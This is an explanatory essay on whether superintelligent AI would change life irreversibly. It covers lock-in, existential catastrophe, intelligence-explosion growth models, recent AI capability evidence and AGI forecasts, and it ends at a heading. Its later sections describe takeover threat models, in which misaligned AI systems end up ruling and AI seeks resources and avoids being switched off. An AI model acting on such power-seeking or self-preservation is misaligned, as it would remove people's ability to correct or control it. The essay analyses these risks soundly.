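# Whether superintelligent AI will change life irreversibly, and how to prepare for an uncertain outcome

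## What does it mean to say that superintelligence would change life irreversibly?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Nobody has built such a system. For about sixty years, mathematicians and philosophers have argued that it would differ from every earlier invention because it could take over the work of inventing. Some add that people could never undo the resulting change to human life. That last claim combines several others, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

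### Machines that outthink people

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

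Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*). Researchers today would describe this condition in terms of alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals that its designers or users intend. Good nonetheless supported building such a machine, and his paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building one early.

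The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it would run on and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but he excluded them because they are not single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. His answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) describes a machine that improves itself in ever faster cycles and reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours. He thought the transition would be pivotal even if it came gradually.

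Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person can, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) assume only AI that matches people at every task and costs no more than they do. They argue that this would be enough to make it feasible to preserve a social order for millions of years, and say superintelligence does not seem important to the argument. If they are right, life could change irreversibly before superintelligence exists.

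### Tegmark's three stages of life

Tegmark treats the same transition as a step in the history of life. In the book excerpt that became Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. Life replicates information rather than matter. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges existing atoms in the same pattern as the original. He uses "hardware" for an organism's body and "software" for the knowledge and procedures it uses to turn what it senses into action.

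Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software. Many bacteria, for example, find sugar by reversing their flagella to change direction if the concentration has dropped over the last couple of seconds. They inherit this rule in their DNA rather than learning it. Life 2.0, such as humans, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software by learning. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store roughly 100 terabytes and human DNA about a gigabyte, so most of what an adult knows could not have been there at birth. Learning is also faster than evolution. Bacteria need many generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, while a girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy starts avoiding peanuts at once. Life 3.0 would design its hardware too. The boundaries are fuzzy, and Tegmark suggests 1.1 for mice and 2.1 for present-day people, who can have pacemakers and artificial knees.

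*The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review in Physics Today, objects that Tegmark's definition of life should include an electronic thermostat. This seems mistaken, since a thermostat does not copy itself. Impett makes a stronger objection in *Prometheus Wired*, which is that Tegmark's stages depend on a complete separation of hardware from software. Today's computers have that separation, but brains do not divide the two so cleanly. Tegmark's own figure for human software is an estimate of how much information synapses can hold, and synapses are part of the body. The stages are best treated as a rough measure of how much of itself a living thing can redesign.

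They also don't imply that changes are permanent. Bacteria did not vanish when humans arrived. A being that could redesign its own body and mind would be better able than people to undo past changes, and to stop anyone else from undoing them. Tegmark's book then sketches twelve possible aftermaths, from "Egalitarian Utopia" to "Self-Destruction", to compare them rather than to forecast.

### Four claims in one word

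A change is irreversible when nobody can feasibly restore the options that existed before it. Such a change destroys what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Saying that superintelligence would change life irreversibly can mean any of four claims, which vary greatly in strength.

Calling the change irreversible may mean only that nobody can uninvent the technology. This is true of nearly everything that enough people know how to make. A society can still live without such a technology for a long time, though perhaps not if its rivals keep it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was fairly isolated. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the Japanese government re-armed, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped outsiders, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest.

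Predicting human extinction is a much stronger claim. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, so the gradual change of our descendants into another species would not count as extinction. He finds it far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable, and such a species might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

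Others mean that one set of values, or one group of rulers, would become permanent. People would go on living, perhaps comfortably, but no later generation could change those values or replace those rulers.

Sometimes the claim is only that early events keep shaping later ones, which is called path dependence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that people who could write have influenced today's world more than people who lived before writing, citing the people who wrote the Bible. Their influence has lasted for many centuries without settling what believers think, partly because nobody can ask them about a new moral dilemma. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists "persistent path-dependence" alongside lock-in as a way for events within our lifetimes to affect who ends up with power and which values and institutions prevail.

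Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. For instance, the fact that nobody can uninvent AI is no reason to think that a ruler who used it would stay in power.

### Lock-in

There is no sharp line between fixed values and path dependence, so a definition of lock-in has to draw one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty. An important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still cannot predict the weather. Extinction is one example of lock-in. A less obvious one is a future in which independent groups settle space in different directions and can never again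 coordinate, which leaves them permanently without any common rule. Global value lock-in, the case that most concerns Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, happens when the values of all powerful actors narrow to a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it, typically for at least millions of years.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this depends on whose abilities one considers, which is often hard to specify. For example, a government might hand the enforcement of its constitution to AI systems that have the power to make an amendment but are built never to support one. Whether an amendment is "possible" then depends on what the word means, but its probability is plainly low. Their definition requires only that change be improbable, so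 the constitution would count as locked in.

As they admit, the definition treats alike a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions forever and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The ruler's subjects cannot undo what he did, whereas the society could reverse course but does not want to. That difference matters to anyone judging whether to fear a permanent change. There are also mixed cases, such as an institution that could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, like democratic voting or moral reflection.

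### Existential catastrophe

Lock-in can be good or bad. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of the good future it could have had. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Both can apply even if humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes all power from people and conserves them much as people conserve giant pandas.

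The difficult word is "potential". If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. The best possible future is as good as before, yet it would be odd to deny that something catastrophic had happened. Her remedy is to use expected value, the average over possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

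E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction, say 50% or 90%. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the future be worth 100 in expectation now and 0 after extinction, and let the dictatorship leave a 1% chance of recovering the full 100 and a 99% chance of a future worth 5. Expected value falls to 5.95. That is a loss of about 94%, so the takeover qualifies at either threshold, in spite of the way out.

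Greaves also describes a dictatorship whose inner circle knows its rule is permanent while everyone else still hopes it will end. If "given C" meant ordinary conditional probability, the eventual discovery of the truth would also count as a catastrophe, because it would sharply lower expectations. She prefers to count only what an event causes, so the catastrophe occurs at the takeover. A society could therefore pass the point of no return without learning of it until later, if at all.

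The formula does not require the loss to last. In another of Greaves's cases, admittedly unrealistic, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century, and the world returns to normal after 2200. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, even though the world recovers. Real disasters can also be severe without being permanent. Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely register on a graph of world population. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes "endurable" harms, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which kill them or permanently cripple their prospects.

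A lasting change can also be fairly small. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Few would call a 5% loss drastic, but it outweighs the benefit of removing the risk. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

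### Testing the definitions on history

Farming was a large and lasting change. The earliest farmers could have gone back to foraging, but humanity as a whole no longer can, because foraging could not feed the present population. It is less clear that farming was ever a lock-in. People took it up independently in several regions, and a well-informed observer might have expected it all along, in which case its arrival removed little uncertainty. A change can be irreversible simply because it was always going to happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that farming probably shifted values from egalitarianism towards acceptance of hierarchy, and people whose values have been shaped by a change cannot judge neutrally whether to undo it.

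Countries can reduce or dismantle their nuclear arsenals, but the knowledge of how to build the weapons is permanent. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them, and the United States and Russia hold far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War. The invention of nuclear weapons made the danger of nuclear war permanent, but it did not settle whether such a war will destroy civilisation.

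The World Health Organization declared the world free of smallpox in 1980. Somebody could still undo this, since laboratories in the United States and Russia keep the virus, but eradication lasts because almost nobody wants to bring the disease back.

The last known passenger pigeon died in an American zoo in 1914, but extinction had become inevitable earlier, when hunters left too few wild birds to sustain the species. The loss was a small change for humanity. It is irreversible with current technology, but may not be forever if genetic engineers can one day fully recreate the bird. Advanced AI could likewise restore some lost options and remove others.

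An irreversible change can be good. A secure and lasting end to slavery would meet the definition of lock-in, and most people would welcome it. The world has not yet achieved this, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union brought back forced labour on an enormous scale long after the abolitions of the nineteenth century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent later. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as a catastrophe would lower it. Greaves adopts the term and includes "friendly" advanced AI among her possible examples. But a society can believe its institutions are right when they are not, and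 a slave-owning society with the means to make its own permanent might have done so with a clear conscience.

It remains uncertain whether superintelligence will come, whether its effects will last, and whether they will be good. Good's argument addresses the first question. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses the second, but it mostly discusses what would be feasible and only briefly what is likely. People who agreed about every fact could still disagree about the third. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether even human extinction would be bad. This is especially unclear on a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now and not on people it might bring into existence.

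## Is superintelligence coming, and how fast could it change the world?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes no dates or speeds, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse of the Oxford research group Forethought, estimates both. They conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. That period would begin soon after AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research involves, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity with human researchers. They think parity is likely within twenty years and quite possibly much sooner.

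### A century squeezed into ten years

To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered or invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events had sped up equally, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

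The speed-up could change the course of history as well as its dates, because people would not think or negotiate ten times faster and many institutions run on fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators met to consider emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law requires them to give 15 days' notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century takes its full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

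MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession, with little time to think about any of them. They do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

### How fast research effort could grow

The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year. The supply of AI researchers could grow much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends lasted until AI research effort matched human research effort, companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, comparing an annual increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. By another measure, the supply of AI researchers would double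 about 82 times as often as the supply of human researchers.

Their argument can hold even if growth slows considerably. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing by the time AI reaches parity, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it rises 25-fold a year because AI systems keep improving the software that AI runs on.

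Such a feedback loop could easily fizzle out. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 must have helped Xerox's engineers develop better photocopiers, but no explosion in photocopier technology followed. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

### The growth equation

More research effort does not produce proportionally more progress. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow an equation from the economics of growth:

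growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, which means that ten times as many researchers make progress only 5.6 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. They set β, which reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, at 2.4, so once technology has doubled, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the growth it did before. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimated β from American data for 1930 to 2015 but assumed λ.

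If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows at a steady 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Over a century, that raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold. Achieving the same rise in a decade would take growth of 12.5% a year, ten times the usual rate.

For growth to rise tenfold at once, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so research effort, S, has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so to sustain that growth, research effort must also keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold.

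The calculation so far counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore replace S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P does not grow, C^(0.7 × 0.75) has to rise tenfold, so C must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.525), or about 80. Thinking must then also grow by about 57% a year, which, combined with the 80-fold rise, comes to roughly 7,400-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse round their own allowance up to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, thinking grows a thousand times more than that.

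The weakest part of the argument is its formula, which multiplies thinking and physical inputs together, so that enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic formula, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. They adjust it so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect as in the original. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth only about thirteenfold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Once they include that, they concede, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. Nobody has observed a ten-million-fold increase in research effort, so we can't tell from past data which formula is right.

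Their other reasons for optimism about speed do not depend on the equation. Overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials continued at their old pace. Scientists with almost unlimited thinking available could design far better experiments and sometimes replace them with simulations. Physical inputs would probably grow too, once robots could build factories and more robots. In one of their illustrations, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are making new factories at any time, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. That is very fast for heavy industry, but far slower than the software growth in either scenario.

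### Why invention might not change much quickly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Lab progress can be very quick while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, which took decades.

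AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers examined its use in a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful. Products also improve through use, and a company testing driverless cars on public roads can't safely do so a thousand times faster. Employers also can't learn much about an AI's usefulness from its exam results, because a lawyer's job isn't answering bar exam questions.

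MacAskill and Moorhouse already answer part of this. They accept that inventions might take a few years to have an effect, and say that this would delay the century in a decade but not prevent it. That is true if the delay is fixed. But if society can absorb only so many new technologies a year, faster invention just increases the number of inventions waiting to be used. Their equation does not account for this possibility. It measures technology by productivity across the whole economy, which rises only when people put inventions to use, and its parameters come from a period when adoption roughly kept pace with invention.

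Slow adoption is less reassuring about irreversible change than about jobs or living standards. A new medicine helps few people until thousands of hospitals use it, but a new weapon or a new way of breaking into computers can do great harm in the hands of one government or a few criminals. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if most countries hold back from rapid automation, a country that doesn't could soon own most of the world's factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for changes that need widespread cooperation.

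### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. After the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker responded with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He accepts that the dangers of AI are real but thinks "doomerism", the expectation of catastrophe, may be counterproductive. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

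Pinker objects that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a single scale running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in how AI models score on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a person because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship clearly is larger.

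Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. A system with uneven abilities can still surpass people at everything if its weakest abilities keep improving. Pinker's past predictions also support Alexander's case. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did so the following year. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander agrees that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

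Pinker adds that a system, however clever, can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. A common factor in test scores doesn't answer this objection, because tests measure how well a model handles questions whose answers somebody already has, whereas a new drug may fail for reasons that nobody could have deduced. The objection suggests that a superintelligence would still have to wait for results, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation is also weakest on this point.

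Pinker also says in his letter that stories such as the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. People evolved to compete for status, but a machine need not have inherited that urge. The usual reply is that a machine could try to dominate without the urge, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. The argument about speed does not depend on this dispute, since even perfectly obedient AI researchers could compress a century of progress into a decade for whoever gave them orders.

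Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay published on 23 November that again distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. By then, there was new evidence about what AI could do.

### What AI systems can do so far

MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in March 2025 that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. They took the figure from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026 METR had measured one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks could not give reliable results beyond that length, so this measure can't show whether the trend has continued since.

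Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one number, which Alexander uses as a kind of IQ for AI. The research institute Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen quickly and very steadily since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, whereas an intelligence explosion should eventually make it accelerate.

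The companies' own figures on AI research suggest a sharper change. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In the same month OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needed human help in more than half of its successes on tasks of four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

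AI's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work. Actual gains could be larger if AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, or smaller if people spend their time checking what it did. Either way, doing 26% of the work is far from enough for the tenfold acceleration in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, though AI's share was close to zero six months earlier.

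### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

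Early news reports called the claim unverified, but a day later, on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier claim with the same name. Several separate programs then checked the logic, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument. The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

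According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out crucial steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that no human yet fully understands them.

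The proof is strong evidence that AI has no ceiling just below the best human minds, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the world is about to change quickly. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects no sudden new technology from the proof, although it turns hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis into established theorems. Human understanding may now be the slow part. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic, predicts an "arduous" journey to rigorous human understanding, and defends the institute's unhurried process for judging solutions.

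### Wang's warning

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* sets out his argument that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will probably automate it and then improve themselves. He thinks models already have the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, but still need specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

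Wang's conclusion does not follow as easily as he suggests. A computer can check a proof without using anything from the outside world, which is why 17 million lines took only a day. An AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes time and scarce chips, however easy the idea was to think of. The gaps that Wang lists as remaining are the same ones that Narayanan, Kapoor and Pinker expect to hold AI back.

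Wang also has a stake in the matter because he runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, though it is not obvious which way that might bias him. In one post, he said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path". In another the next day, he added that this path was not inevitable. He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also said Mark Zuckerberg wants every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on customers rather than on AI that improves itself. Wang did not promise in either post that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with most of the warning but complained that Wang gave no hint of what the alternative path would be. Several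 American politicians took the warning as a reason to pause advanced AI development, which Wang had not proposed.

### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by more than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in February 2025, the typical forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was that the first general AI system (AGI) would arrive in mid-2030. By July 2026, that forecast had slipped to October 2032, despite AI's progress in between. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median forecast for AGI was 2050, while a separate group of people with excellent forecasting records gave 2047. Both of these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

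Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Metaculus question sets particular tests, including a long conversation in which the system must pass for human, while the institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. Based on recent test results, the institute also thinks its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. All these forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. None of them is about superintelligence, which could take a few months longer or many years longer.

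## Could AI make a social order last for millions of years?

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only human-level AI, so it does not depend on when superintelligence arrives or how fast AI improves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such AI would let people record a complicated set of values without losing any detail, and build institutions whose AI staff would faithfully pursue those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could continue for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

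No government has lasted even 10,000 years, which seems to count against the claim that AI could make a social order last for millions. Proponents reply that past governments fell for reasons that AI could largely remove.

### Why past regimes did not last

Foreign armies destroyed some past regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A foreign country can also undermine a regime just by being richer and happier. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states in extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005). If they cut their future leaders off from the outside world, they fall behind their rivals, but if they don't, those leaders may stop believing in the system. Replying on Econlib (2010) to a writer who blamed corruption for the fall of the Soviet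 Union, Caplan instead blames half-hearted communists such as Gorbachev, who were not ruthless enough to keep power.

Caplan thinks the deaths of rulers changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China more than anything else did. Research on dictators seems at first to contradict him. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left in any other way. A ruler who dies in office usually leaves loyal followers, who have good reason to agree on a successor because they want to keep their privileges. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

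But a regime can outlive its ruler and still change its policies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving autocrat leaves. Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's repression, Brezhnev brought much of it back, and Gorbachev relaxed it again, all under the same party. And even with an 87% chance of surviving each ruler's death, a regime that lost its ruler every twenty years would have only an even chance of lasting a century.

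New technology can also change which values spread. The printing press, for instance, helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such changes would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

Even the most powerful rulers of the past also depended on people who could turn against them. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* counts 43 violent deaths among 69 Roman emperors, including suicides and deaths in battle. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that when protests bring down a modern autocrat, it is typically because the security forces have refused to protect him or have removed him themselves. A ruler whose soldiers and police were AI systems aligned with him would not have this problem.

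### How reliable the institution would have to be

A million years is 10,000 centuries. If an institution has the same chance p of failing in every century, its chance of lasting through all of them is (1 − p)^10,000. For that chance to be 90%, p has to be roughly 1 in 100,000.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming societies in the Old World, in which all but the earliest states lasted around 200 years. If a state's risk of ending is constant, an average life of 200 years means a 39% chance of ending in any given century. For an institution to last a million years on average, that chance would have to be nearly 4,000 times smaller.

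The institution could become stable gradually. If its risk of failing were 5% in the first century and halved in each century after that, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process, in which the founders could begin by securing a few decades of stability, then use that time to learn how to make the institution last for centuries. This makes lock-in easier to start, but it works only if the risk keeps falling.

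### Storing values without loss

No founder could write down what to do in every situation that might come up over a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing minds instead of documents. One option is whole-brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. Another is an AI system that has spent a long time asking the founders how they would want it to handle difficult cases. When a new dilemma arose, officials could start up the stored mind and ask it.

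Computers store information as bits, each either 0 or 1, and random damage occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and regularly reset every bit to the value that most copies have. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and the stored mind takes up a petabyte, ten times Tegmark's estimate for the synapses of a human brain. After a million years, a single copy would contain about 44 trillion errors. With three copies, compared every day, there would be about 2,000. With five copies, also compared daily, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 10 million.

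Engineers have codes that achieve the same protection with much less storage. Redundancy also protects calculations, if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so even enormous calculations are manageable.

This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore need copies in many places, as well as a working economy to replace old machines. Neither seems hard for a rich civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their case solid, and the arithmetic supports them. But error correction protects only the stored record. Once a perfectly preserved mind was running and had learned about the world, it could still reach conclusions that the institution's founders would have hated.

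### Building AI that acts on the stored values

The institution also needs AI systems that are competent and aligned with its goals. They could make mistakes, but they must never deliberately work against it. Emulated people might be unsuitable because each copy would care about its own happiness, and copies could come into conflict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AI to be easier to control and to arrive sooner.

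They admit that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. They think this could change, because developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations and may learn to read its thoughts. They also argue that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of the alignment problem. The AI would not need to be smarter than people. It could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban anything that competed with it. It also would not have to share the founders' values exactly, since founders might well prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to a thousand generations of heirs.

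The second of these concessions, about slow and expensive AI, applies only once an institution has no serious rivals. Until then, its founders would be competing with people who used whatever worked best, so they would have to either solve a harder version of the problem or gain dominance by agreement.

Alignment may fail altogether, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would probably not leave people in charge of a normal, changeable world. If developers kept building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to align them, those systems would probably end up ruling, and people might lose control for good. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the difficulty of alignment reassuring, but it does not show that the resulting order would be stable. Misaligned AI systems might fight one another or change their own goals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not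 discuss what would follow such a takeover. Their reply also depends on development continuing. If early AI systems were obviously untrustworthy, governments might refuse to give them control of armies and police, and then neither a permanent social order nor a permanent loss of human control need follow.

### Preventing drift

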